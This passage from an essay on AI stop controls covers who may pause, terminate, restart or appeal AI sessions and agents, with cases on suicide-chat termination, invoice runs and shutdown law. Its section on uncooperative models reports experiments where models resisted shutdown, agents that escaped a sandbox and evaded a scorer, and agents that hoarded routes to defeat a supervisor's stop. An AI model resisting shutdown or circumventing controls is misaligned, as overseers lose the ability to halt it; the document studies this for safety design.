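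Authentication can confirm that a stop order came from the employer, but it can't prevent the employer from misusing that power. Suppose the manager uses the clinic's assistant to prepare a complaint about unsafe staffing, and the owners end her session and suspend her account. They can say that the account belongs to the clinic and that she was putting patient records into it, which may be true. They may also want to suppress the complaint. The software receives the same order from the administrator whatever the owners' motive.

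The clinic should be able to cut off the agent's access to patient records immediately, but it doesn't need to destroy the manager's draft to do that. Keeping a copy of the draft that neither side can alter would protect the patients without letting the owners erase evidence against themselves.

People can also misuse a stop against someone in their own household. If a man runs the family's AI account, he may be able to end his wife's session while she is asking how to leave him. A parent has good reasons to hold the same power over a young child's account, and software can't easily distinguish a worried father from a controlling husband. Providers can reduce the danger by giving every adult a separate account that nobody else in the household can close. They should also let any adult leave a shared plan without asking whoever pays for it.

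### Providers and governments as censors

A provider can use a policy stop to keep users away from an awkward subject. Shapira and colleagues ran one agent on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When they asked about a news report on the 20-year prison sentence of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off with an unknown-error message. The same happened when they asked about research into what Chinese models refuse to discuss. One reply broke off after a sentence in Chinese declining to answer for now and suggesting a change of subject.

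The researchers tried only a few topics and couldn't see the company's rules, so they can't show who ordered the stops. But that sentence makes an ordinary fault unlikely. Reading the news doesn't make a user a danger to anyone. Moonshot's defenders could reply that it has to obey the law of the one-party state where it is based and that every provider refuses some subjects, which is a reason to blame the company less. The false error message made matters worse because a user who sees it may spend an hour trying to fix her own software.

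A provider may also have both safety and commercial reasons for a rule, as with Anthropic's restrictions on building advanced language models. Outsiders can't tell from one blocked request which reason mattered more. They would learn more by comparing how the provider treats the same work by a partner, a rival and its own staff.

Governments can reach further than any single company. The suspension of Fable 5 affected every user, so it was impossible to hide. If officials used the narrower power in H.R. 9917 against one journalist's account, hardly anybody else would notice. A narrow power is useful because officials sometimes need to stop one dangerous user without punishing millions of others. But that is a good defence only if the user eventually learns of the order and the provider can't pass it off as a fault.

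Letting anyone trigger a stop will cause more false alarms, but each can be small and brief if the stop affects only one task. Misuse should be rarer when only a few people can stop everyone's sessions, but a single case can do enormous damage. It therefore makes sense to let many people order a short, narrow pause and to restrict who may order a long or wide stop.

### Matching safeguards to triggers

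| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Impostors | An authorised person may have a bad motive, and an owner may have lost her phone | User stops sent from a distance; orders from administrators |
| Two-person approval | One person's grudge or mistake | It takes time, and the second person may simply agree | Wide or lasting policy stops by providers and administrators |
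| Rate limits | Repeated triggering by planted text or complaints | An attacker can use up the limit and then act | Automatic privacy and policy stops |
| Penalties | Deliberate misuse by people or companies that can be identified | They may deter honest people and don't reach anonymous ones | Stops by administrators, providers and site owners |
| Logs | Secret or unexplained stops | They help only afterwards, and an abuser may control them | All three triggers |

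A user stop needs the lightest protection. If the manager is already logged in, pressing the button should be enough, and a password prompt would only delay her. A stop sent from another device should come from her account, but if the sender can't prove they are the manager, the harness can still pause for a few minutes and notify her. She should also be able to stop her own agent as often as she wants.

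Privacy stops need limits on their scope as well as their frequency. A complaint about one letter should hold back only that letter, even if the same person complains ten times. If text in an attachment keeps setting off the detector, the harness can set that attachment aside and continue with the other emails. People should not be penalized for mistaken complaints, because those whose data is exposed often can't know exactly what the software has recorded.

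If a harness limits automatic policy stops and ignores any alarms past the limit, an attacker can set off a few harmless ones first and then do the damage. If it shuts the agent down at the limit, an attacker can set off alarms to force a shutdown. It is better to hold the suspicious action and ask a person, as Claude Code does after three blocks in a row.

Requiring two people to approve a stop would be dangerous if nobody could stop an attack until a colleague answered the phone. One administrator should be able to halt the clinic's agent at once, with the stop lapsing after a few hours unless a second person confirms it. A resentful administrator could then cause only a few hours of disruption. This rule wouldn't suit an agent suspected of attacking other systems, because the agent would start running again if the second person were asleep.

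Penalties matter most for companies and officials, who can do the most damage and are the easiest to find. A prankster who pulls a railway alarm may get away, but a provider knows which account it suspended. If a provider had to compensate customers for stops it ordered in bad faith, it would have a reason to check its motives first. Requiring compensation for every honest mistake would go too far, because a provider might then hesitate during a real attack.

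The person affected by a stop needs a copy of the log, because a log that only an employer or husband can read does little to help the employee or wife. The provider can leave out details that would help an attacker get past a detector, but it should never call a deliberate stop an error.

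## When stopping a session does harm or leaves work running

Letting many people order a short pause is sensible only if the pause does no harm. Engineers want a halted machine to reach a safe state, where people can leave the machine and whatever it was acting on without further harm. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because the escalator is usually safe once it has stopped, but trained operators shut down a chemical plant because it may not be. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to halt in a safe state but, as Perez points out, doesn't specify what counts as one.

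Most chats are safe to stop at any moment. People disagree about chats with someone who is thinking about suicide.

### What the Raine family asks for

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about harming himself. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) asks for an injunction requiring "automatic conversation-termination when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". That wording could cover any talk of self-harm or only talk of methods. Elsewhere it asks for termination for "self-harm content", which is broader. A teenager who mentioned that she had hurt herself last year would lose the chat under the broad version but not the narrow one.

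The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that no safeguard then ended the conversations, alerted his parents or directed him to human help. According to *News Alert* (2025), a press sheet about the amended complaint, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm conversations until May 2024, when OpenAI issued a new version instructing it to "not change or quit the conversation". ChatGPT then allegedly encouraged Adam and gave him instructions. If this is true, it is the best argument for termination, since there is little reason to preserve a conversation that is making a crisis worse.

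OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product. Even if OpenAI's count is right, a chatbot that repeatedly directs a user to seek help can still do harm in its other replies.

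The complaint often treats refusing a request and ending a conversation as the same thing, although a user can still send another message after a refusal. It says OpenAI automatically terminated conversations over copyright requests, but elsewhere describes that safeguard as a hard refusal. ChatGPT's earlier rule on self-harm also called for a refusal, with "I can't answer that" as the suggested reply. The parents separately ask for refusals that users cannot get around when they ask about suicide methods, which could block the dangerous information without closing the chat. Termination would cut off other harmful replies too, but only until the user opened a new chat.

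### What happens to the person cut off

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that was about a million people a week. A broad termination rule would cut many of them off, including some who had told nobody else.

Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot can cause a new injury if a user confides in it and begins to feel safe, and a scripted notice then replaces its sympathetic replies. The user may take this as rejection, feel ashamed and become less willing to ask anyone for help. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and compare it to a therapist ending treatment without arranging a transition, which the profession regards as abandonment, though they accept that a chatbot isn't a therapist. Their paper is a viewpoint with no new data,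 and its main example is one anonymous social media post.

Other evidence supports this, but it is limited. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, reports that some users felt abandoned or disoriented after a chatbot ended a high-risk conversation without explanation, but it cites only one source. The research institute Sentio describes an experiment in which a chatbot engaged less as users disclosed more suicide risk. Its first reply had about an 85% chance of naming the risk when a user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only about a 27% chance when a user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in 41% of its replies.

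Sentio also cites clinical findings that asking someone directly about suicide doesn't plant the idea, and that treatments that address suicidal thoughts work better than those that avoid the subject. These findings give good reason to doubt that silence is the cautious choice, but they come from clinical care, so they don't show that a chatbot helps by continuing to talk. To find out, researchers would have to compare people whose chats ended with similar people whose chats continued.

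Automatic termination also depends on detection, and the systematic review reports that chatbots correctly flagged only 56.6% of self-harm prompts, even for statements as explicit as "I want to die". *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that newer models respond much better to direct statements, but it also describes a test in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. Automatic termination would therefore trigger most reliably for people who say plainly that they are in trouble, and they may be the most willing to accept help.

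The usual threshold for stopping a session weighs the harm of wrong stops against the harm of missed ones, and it assumes that a correct stop does some good. If ending the chat harms a suicidal user even when the detector is right, no detector score justifies ending it.

### Handing over without hanging up

Providers mostly try to redirect people in crisis. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Crisis Now that chatbots usually tell someone who says they are suicidal, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". Anthropic's rule against Claude ending a conversation with someone at imminent risk fits this approach.

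OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a longer procedure, in which no step ends the chat. ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, shows local helplines and encourages the user to contact someone. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to nominate a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message with no transcript.

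OpenAI aims to complete the staff review within an hour. That is fast for a large company, but someone in immediate danger may need help sooner. Nobody joins the chat, and the contact, who may be asleep, is only asked to check in on the user. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, regards having clinicians or trained staff review conversations as the ideal approach to a crisis, but it found no agreed standard for identifying a crisis.

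Ni and Yang propose a gradual handover, which they present as a hypothesis for others to test. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. If the conversation triggers a safety rule, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, explains the rule in plain words and offers at least two options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It then checks that the plan works for the user.

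Their proposal's main weakness is that it leaves the same model in charge. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's warnings can weaken over a long conversation. Users can also weaken them on purpose. In Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Dr Whiteside describes people sharing scripts that tell a chatbot to act as a therapist and never refer them to professionals. She wants "hard stops on encouraging harm", which would restrict what a chatbot may write without necessarily closing the chat.

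A provider could instead replace the model and keep the chat open. When the risk looks serious, separate software would switch the conversation to a tightly restricted model or a fixed set of replies and call in a trained person. The user could not turn this off, although she could still leave. A mistaken switch would do little harm, so fairly weak evidence could be enough to justify one.

### Thirty invoices

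Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose the clinic's agent is paying thirty supplier invoices. For each one, it sends the payment to the bank, marks the invoice as paid in the clinic's accounts and emails the supplier. The manager presses Stop just after the bank accepts the eighteenth payment, before the agent marks the invoice as paid.

| Kind of stop | What it leaves behind | When it fits |
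|---|---|---|
| Immediate cut | 17 invoices finished, one paid but listed as unpaid, 12 untouched | The agent may be sending money to a thief |
| Controlled stop at the next checkpoint | 18 finished, 12 untouched | The manager has changed her mind or needs to check something |
| Pause with write access removed | The same mismatch as the immediate cut, but the agent can still read the records and report it | Something looks wrong and nobody knows what |

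If the session is stopped immediately, whoever resumes the run may pay the eighteenth supplier twice. Stopping at a checkpoint between invoices prevents this but takes a few seconds longer. If somebody has tampered with the suppliers' bank details, a badly placed checkpoint could let another payment go through before the session stops. Removing write access blocks further payments but also stops the agent from correcting the accounts, so a person or the harness has to correct them.

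TechTarget, a trade publication, suggests rolling back a transaction that a stop has interrupted, though this loses some of the transaction's data. Rollback works well for a change to the clinic's own database but not for a payment, because the clinic's software can't take money back from the supplier's bank. Storage can also limit rollback. Metere's rollback buffer can use at most half the computer's memory by default, so it can't keep an unlimited history.

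Developers can make many tasks safer to interrupt by choosing the order of the steps. For example, an agent moving patient records to a new system can copy each record and check the copy before deleting the original. Stopping it immediately then leaves a duplicate at worst, whereas stopping an agent that deletes first can destroy a patient's file. Developers can also prevent repeated actions. If the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference number, resuming the payment run can't pay anyone twice. With precautions like these, the manager can press Stop without knowing which step the agent has reached.

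### Plants, trains and stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has stopped under control, then cuts it. Category 2 also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

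An agent's write access, meaning the permissions and credentials that let it change anything, is its closest equivalent to a machine's power. Cutting that access immediately is a category 0 stop. A stop at the next checkpoint is category 1 if the harness withdraws the access afterwards, and category 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary Stop button that leaves the agent's mailbox credentials in place is therefore category 2. That is fine when the manager has changed her mind, but it would not count as an emergency stop under the machinery standard. Pausing the agent and removing its write access prevents further changes as quickly as a category 0 stop, but still lets the agent report what it was doing.

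Shutting everything down at once is dangerous when one part of a system keeps another part safe. If a chemical reactor's contents give off heat as they react, the operators need to stop the feed first and keep the cooling pumps running until the reaction dies down. Cutting power to the whole site would also stop the cooling, so the contents would keep heating up and the rising pressure might burst the vessel. Perez therefore classifies the process plant's shutdown as sequenced, meaning that trained operators carry out the steps in order.

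In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set some hand brakes and left one locomotive running to keep up the pressure in the air brakes. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. With no engine running, air leaked out of the brakes, and the hand brakes were too few to hold the train. It rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people and destroying the town centre. The next month, US regulators issued an emergency order on securing unattended trains.

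The firefighters had good reason to shut down the burning engine, but the train was safe only while the engine ran, and they couldn't tell that from looking at the fire. Shutting down the engine would have been harmless if enough hand brakes had been set.

Stopping an agent can also interrupt a service or trigger a new task. If the clinic's agent forwards urgent messages to the doctor on call, stopping it may leave a patient's message unread all night. When a service has to continue, Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops. Lu, a researcher at Australia's science agency CSIRO, also describes a program that starts a new task if an agent's regular signal stops. In that case, someone has to disable the task before stopping the agent.

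TechTarget, by contrast, recommends that an agent go into a locked or limited mode when it loses its connection to the kill switch, because a network fault could otherwise leave a malfunctioning agent running with nobody able to stop it. This is a good default for an agent that pays invoices, but the agent that forwards urgent messages should still be able to forward them in limited mode.

### Work that continues after the stop

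Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has started. The clinic's agent may have asked a sub-agent to chase overdue invoices, scheduled a batch of reminders for Monday and left a note for other agents to use a new payment template. If the manager ends only the main session, the sub-agent keeps writing to people, the reminders still go out, and next week another agent may follow the note.

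In Lu's account of coordinated shutdown, the system has to record all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved, and keep those records where the agents can't change them. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses the records to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop those agents too.

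A separate verifier then checks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access. It can be simple software, because checking whether a program is still running is much easier than doing the program's job. In an emergency, the verifier should run its checks after the stop so they don't delay it.

Lu designed this procedure for tests of AI systems, where the evaluator controls the surrounding environment. The clinic controls much less, since its agent may have passed work to another company's agent, which the clinic can only ask to stop. Lu's article reports no trial of the procedure, so there is no evidence yet of how much leftover work it would catch. The procedure also depends heavily on complete records, without which the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

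Coordinated shutdown would also be excessive for an ordinary stop. If the manager closes the session because she is going home, the reminders she approved for Monday should still go out. If she stops the agent because it is behaving strangely, nothing it scheduled should run until somebody has checked it. The harness may be unable to distinguish the two cases, so it should hold the scheduled work at once and ask her afterwards. She can release an unnecessary hold with one click, but letting the work run by mistake may send out thirty bad emails.

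Even a complete shutdown can't undo what has already left the system. The bank has accepted eighteen payments, and the suppliers have their emails. Lu concludes that it is important to prevent an agent from reaching outside systems. The clinic can't fully prevent this because it uses the agent to write to people outside, but it can limit how many payments or emails go out before someone looks at them.

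### Stopping a model that doesn't cooperate

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, though generally less often in ordinary scenarios than in contrived ones. Most models in the ShutdownMod tests usually stopped when asked, which contradicts TechTarget's claim that an agent will ignore a kill switch whenever it can. But even the lowest overall failure rate in those tests, 0.8%, would matter in an emergency. At that rate, about ten of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test would have kept running after an order to stop.

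There are also theoretical reasons to expect some resistance to shutdown. A system that pursues goals has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Perez describes theorems by Elliott Thornley showing that agents that meet fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves. Orseau and Armstrong showed that an agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is interrupted repeatedly. These results are about idealised agents, and a language model may not behave like one.

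Training a model to value obedience more may not solve the problem. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards can't express an absolute rule against disobeying a shutdown order, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing the task. The designer has to put the stop order above every other goal, and even then the surrounding system must be able to "handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

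Perez also treats the July attack on Hugging Face as proof that agents now act against their own stop mechanisms outside the laboratory. This slightly overstates the evidence. The agents escaped their sandbox and tried to evade an automated scorer, which shows that they could defeat a control, but not what they would have done if someone had ordered them to stop.

Perez is right, though, that a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. This is harder in a controlled stop than in an immediate cut, because a controlled stop normally gives the agent time to finish, and an uncooperative agent could use that time to do more damage. Ordinary software should therefore do the winding down. When the manager stops the payment run, the harness can block new payments immediately, use the bank's confirmation to mark the eighteenth invoice as paid, and then revoke the agent's access. If it can't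 finish within a few seconds, it should revoke the access anyway and leave a person to correct the accounts.

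## Which stop prevails, who may restart, and who reviews

The manager has halted the payment run after the eighteenth invoice, but the clinic's owners want the other twelve suppliers paid today. A simple rule for such disputes would let anyone affected pause a session, few people terminate it, and even fewer restart it.

The rule makes sense if a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. Han and Boyle (2026) argue in *From Emergence to Reversibility* that stopping needs less evidence than restarting, and they propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. Restrictions approved in advance and limited to a specified risk would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards. Restoring the system would require new evidence and independent approval. The paper concerns groups of cooperating agents and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show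 how well such a rule would settle disputes between people.

### When the user wants to continue

Suppose the clinic really is changing its password system, and the manager wants to send the email that the policy classifier has held. She knows about the change, but the classifier lacks that information. When breaches are rare, most of even a good detector's stops can be mistakes, so she may well be right that this one is. But the staff who would lose their passwords haven't agreed to take the risk, and the person insisting that the email is genuine may be trying to steal those passwords.

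If the manager were the only person who could be harmed, her word should be sufficient after a warning. Since other people could be harmed too, the email should wait until someone outside the session confirms it. A phone call to the clinic's administrator would be enough.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar asymmetry to software. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture registers each agent to an identified person or company and uses software to check the agent's actions against contracts. A monitor trained on a responsible person's past decisions may narrow the agent's permissions or request approval, but never widen them. If the monitor fails, it may miss a bad action, but it can't authorise a forbidden one. The contracts also limit how far it may narrow permissions, because blocking legitimate work could put the agent's owner in breach.

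The simple rule fails because there are too many stops. With the invented figures used earlier, a detector stops about 1,100 sessions in every million. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, a provider with 100 million sessions a day would need about 2,300 reviewers working eight-hour days. Tired reviewers would also start approving requests without reading them. Users therefore need to be able to clear mild stops themselves, so that reviewers can focus on actions that could harm someone else.

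### When the employer wants the work finished

The owners have a good argument for finishing the payment run. The clinic owes the money, pays for the agent and can decide what work its employees do. If the manager could end the run permanently, she could block payment to a supplier she disliked. But she may have noticed that somebody changed the bank details, and a few hours' delay usually costs much less than sending the money to a thief.

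Her stop should take effect even if the owners disagree. The owners should then be able to give the remaining invoices to a colleague, who would find out why she stopped and run the agent under their own login. This would keep the task under the employer's control. The owners shouldn't be able to restart the agent in her name, because she should keep control of what goes out as hers.

The simple rule is too strict about restarts in this case. If the manager needed permission to resume her agent after every stop, she would stop it less often. When she has stopped it for her own reasons and nobody has found a danger to others, she should be able to resume it with one click.

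The rule also assumes that a pause is harmless, which isn't true of the agent that forwards urgent messages to the doctor on call. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted. A hospital, for example, would still have to be able to triage patients. An employer with a working fallback would have less reason to resist a stop.

### When a bystander objects

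Suppose the agent is about to send a staffing report to an outside consultant. The manager wants it sent, but a nurse objects because it mentions her sick leave. If the report goes out, the nurse can't undo the disclosure, while the manager has little to lose. But the manager may have a lawful reason to share the report, and one objection shouldn't delay the parts about everyone else.

The software should hold the passage about the nurse and send the rest. Someone other than the manager can then decide whether the consultant needs the passage. EU law has a precedent for such a narrow remedy. In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice required search engines, under certain conditions, to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name, even when the linked page was lawful and stayed online. Perez points out that this leaves a private company to weigh one person's privacy against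 the public's interest in information. The clinic would face the same difficulty, and employing the nurse would add to it.

A time limit would help. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from a person who appears in it without having consented. The person doesn't need a court order. Two days is quick for a website, but a meeting would need a much shorter limit, because an objection that pauses the captions for an hour has effectively ended them.

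The right to pause a session should belong to people whose voice or image it is capturing, or whose data it is about to send to someone new. Extending that right to "anyone affected" would also be too broad, because a violent partner could then pause the chat in which a woman asks for help.

### When an administrator overrides a privacy pause

The privacy detector has held a letter containing a patient's health number. The administrator sees that it is addressed to the patient's own specialist and wants to release it. The detector identified the number correctly but had no information about the referral, and a delay could harm the patient. However, the clinic benefits from finishing the work while the patient bears the risk of a mistake, and she won't know that anyone released the letter.

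The administrator should be able to release one letter to one recipient and record why. Turning off the detector, or releasing a hundred letters at once, should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for clearing the backlog, such as a data protection officer. If the pause began because the patient withdrew her consent, the administrator should be able to override it only if the clinic has another legal basis for sending the letter.

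Under the simple rule, the administrator would be one of the few people allowed to restart the work, even though she has an interest in doing so. Han and Boyle raise a similar concern about changes that speed up a system but weaken a control, because the people who gain from the speed may not bear the risk. A better rule would let people restart a session themselves when it could harm only them, and otherwise require approval from someone with no stake in finishing the work.

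### Three proposals for dividing the power

| Party | Perez | Blycha and colleagues | Feldgoise and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual stop on physical equipment; protected copies of their own vital records | Powers that depend on their contract, unless they are the agent's responsible principal | No part in choosing the intervention |
| Deployers | A duty to keep a working stop where they have control; a right to see the provider's testing procedures | Setting the agent's limits in advance, answering its requests for approval and ordering revocation | Carrying out a stop if they control the mechanism |
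| Providers | A duty to keep a working stop and to let outside evaluators inspect their models | Duties and liability agreed by contract | Carrying out a stop if they control the mechanism |
| State | Emergency orders to infrastructure companies, with limits and review | Running or accrediting a registry of agents | Finding the least disruptive effective stop, contacting whoever controls it and verifying the result |

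Perez identifies at least six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. A stop at one can leave work running at another, so he would require everyone who would have to help stop the agent to agree on a plan before deployment.

His emergency orders would identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and expire after a short period unless officials showed they were still needed. They would also state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that they had been met. These safeguards would matter a great deal in a case like the suspension of Fable 5, but they wouldn't settle a dispute between the manager and her employer. His proposal that the law could require a delay before some actions became irreversible would help with that. If the bank held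 the clinic's payments for an hour, the manager and the owners could argue before the money was gone.

Blycha and colleagues propose a graduated response, in which the system can narrow an agent's permissions if ending its authority would cause a large loss. A contract can also give the other side notice and time to correct a breach before revocation. Regulators already use similar, milder remedies. In a 2023 US recall of about two million Teslas, a software update added driver alerts and restrictions while the cars stayed on the road.

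If revocation goes ahead, it cancels the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. Other companies' software should then refuse to deal with these agents. A company that hasn't yet received the revocation may keep accepting a credential until it expires, so short-lived credentials are safer. Under common law, a principal may still be bound by deals with people who reasonably believed the agent had authority. If the clinic revokes its agent's authority at ten o'clock and a supplier who hasn't heard accepts an order at five past, the clinic may have to pay.

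This suits two companies with a contract much better than it suits the patient, who has no contract to protect her. Notice periods make sense for a late payment but not for a phishing attack, so the contract has to distinguish the two. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among their open questions.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to prefer the least disruptive stop that works, and the same rule would settle some private disputes. If the manager wants the agent out of the supplier correspondence and the administrator wants it switched off entirely, the administrator should have to explain why the narrower stop wouldn't work. During an attack, she may reasonably act first and explain later.

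### What has to change before a restart

The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The return also involved new pilot training and recertification. Perez notes that it didn't depend on completing the accident investigation. The same was true of the Boeing 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 over battery failures and allowed to fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method.

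An AI restart could likewise depend on removing the danger, even if nobody had fully explained the danger. The steps needed to remove it depend on what was stopped.

| What stopped | What must change first | Who should approve the restart |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Remove the draft, file or instruction that caused the stop, and cancel old approvals | The user, or someone outside the session if others are at risk |
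| An account | After a theft, replace the passwords and access tokens; after misuse, show that the reason for suspension no longer applies | A person at the provider who didn't order the suspension |
| An agent | Correct the fault, repeat the conditions that exposed it, and test the stop control | The deployer's administrator, plus an independent tester if the agent harmed outsiders |

California's proposed PAUSE Act, which did not become law, set a condition for restarting a single chat. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided what to do. The provider could not have described the pause as a punishment. This would have been kinder than an unexplained cutoff, but a user in danger could still have had to wait for a busy moderator. The moderator would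 also have worked for the provider, so the review would not have been independent.

A fixed account suspension, such as OpenAI's seven-day limit, is easy to understand and may deter misuse. But the end of the suspension doesn't show that the account is safe, because a thief could still have the password.

An agent is the hardest of the three to restart safely because it may have learned or saved something since the last test. Han and Boyle describe a delivery system whose supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes. The agents later learn to save old routes, so deliveries continue when the supervisor withholds new ones. The clinic could have the same problem if it stopped payments by withholding suppliers' bank details and the agent had kept a copy. Before restarting the agent, the clinic should check that the stop still works.

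Han and Boyle would let a restarted system keep knowledge that someone has checked, but not approvals given before the stop. They also warn that an agent whose job is to repair failures may treat a deliberate stop as a fault and restore the connection. The agent should be able to propose a repair, but a separate process that the agents can't change should decide whether to allow it.

Some designs let an agent restart without anyone's approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that ends when a stated condition is met or an optional time limit runs out. If the clinic's agent were waiting for someone to approve a payment, it could go ahead without approval once the time limit ran out. The agent should normally stay paused at that point, unless the pause is putting someone in danger.

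Government orders, by contrast, should expire by default. Without an expiry date, officials could keep a company offline by doing nothing. If the danger remains, they should have to renew the order and give current reasons.

### Reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act contains rights that would help a suspended user, but they fit chatbots poorly. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users when those users ask them to. If a host suspends a user because her content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must tell her why, state the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automation and explain how she can challenge the decision.

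A chatbot provider that stores conversations and uploaded files is arguably a host. It could reply that its main service is generating text and that storage is incidental. Even if it is a host, Article 17 covers restrictions based on information the user provided, so it may not apply when the provider stops an agent over a draft the agent wrote by itself.

Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to offer a free complaints procedure for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so software can't make them alone. An online platform is a host that also distributes users' information to the public, so the article could cover a service where people publish their own chatbots, but probably not the clinic's private email agent.

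The EU AI Act offers little more help. According to Perez, people can ask for an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems and complain to an authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Colorado will give people a right to human review of some harmful automated decisions from January 2027, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights suit someone who was refused a loan and wants a new decision rather than a halt to the system, but they don't clearly help someone whose session has been stopped.

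To get a stop reversed, users therefore depend mainly on the company that imposed it, through procedures such as Anthropic's appeal form and OpenAI's identity checks.

A provider should give its reasons when it stops a session and let the user appeal to a person. The deadline for answering should depend on how damaging a delay would be. A month may be acceptable for a hobby account, but a clinic that depends on its agent needs an answer within a day, and people in a live meeting need one within minutes. If a person can't respond that quickly, the provider should use the narrowest stop that prevents the harm it is responding to.

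A provider that loses an appeal could restore the clinic's account and suspend it again the next morning, so a successful appeal should bar another suspension on the same evidence. The US government did something similar after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. When a court blocked its six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling as too broad, the government withdrew the moratorium and issued another to the same effect. The court found the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the original order.

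### Paying for a wrong or late stop

Liability affects how readily a provider stops a session. Under the earlier formula, if a missed breach does nineteen times as much harm as a wrongful stop, the provider should stop when the chance of a breach is above 5%. If it had to pay for all the harm from missed breaches but only a tenth of the harm from wrongful stops, it would save money by stopping at about 0.5%. If those shares were reversed, it would wait until about 34%. It would have a financial reason to use the 5% threshold only if it paid the same share of both harms.

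Providers would hesitate to stop sessions if they had to compensate users for sessions stopped by honest mistake but paid nothing for stopping too late. If they paid a similar share of the harm from mistaken stops and late ones, they would have less reason to err in either direction. Courts would still find the shares hard to calculate, because the harm that a correct stop prevented never happened.

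Contracts can settle some of this by fixing the damages for a wrongful or late stop in advance. They do little for outsiders such as the patient, who would need a claim under general law. The law on late stops is also unsettled. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations cover the attack on Hugging Face. The case may clarify what precautions a developer owes to outsiders, but it is too early to tell what a court will require.

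### Keeping proof without keeping the letter

Appeals and lawsuits need evidence, so after a privacy stop the clinic needs proof of what happened that doesn't leave the patient's letter exposed.

A sealed log would keep the letter encrypted, and the clinic could open it only with a second key held by an outside reviewer. EU data protection law already allows something similar. Companies can refuse to erase data they need for legal claims, and people who need data for their own claims can ask a company to keep it without otherwise using it. The seal should have an end date. For example, if nobody appeals within thirty days, the software could delete the letter unless another law requires the clinic to keep it.

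A minimal record would contain the time, the rule, the blocked action and a hash (a short code computed from the file). If someone later produced the letter, a reviewer could compute its hash and confirm that it was the same file. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar public registry, which contains no names, contract text or personal data. The parties keep the full records themselves. Anyone with an earlier signed copy of the registry could detect changes, but outside tests couldn't show that it included every record.

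Hashing does not always hide what is in a record. If the software hashed a ten-digit health number by itself, a computer could try all ten billion possibilities and find the match within minutes. Adding a long secret value to the number before hashing it would prevent this. A minimal record also can't show whether the detector misunderstood the letter, so it is better evidence that a stop happened than that the stop was justified.

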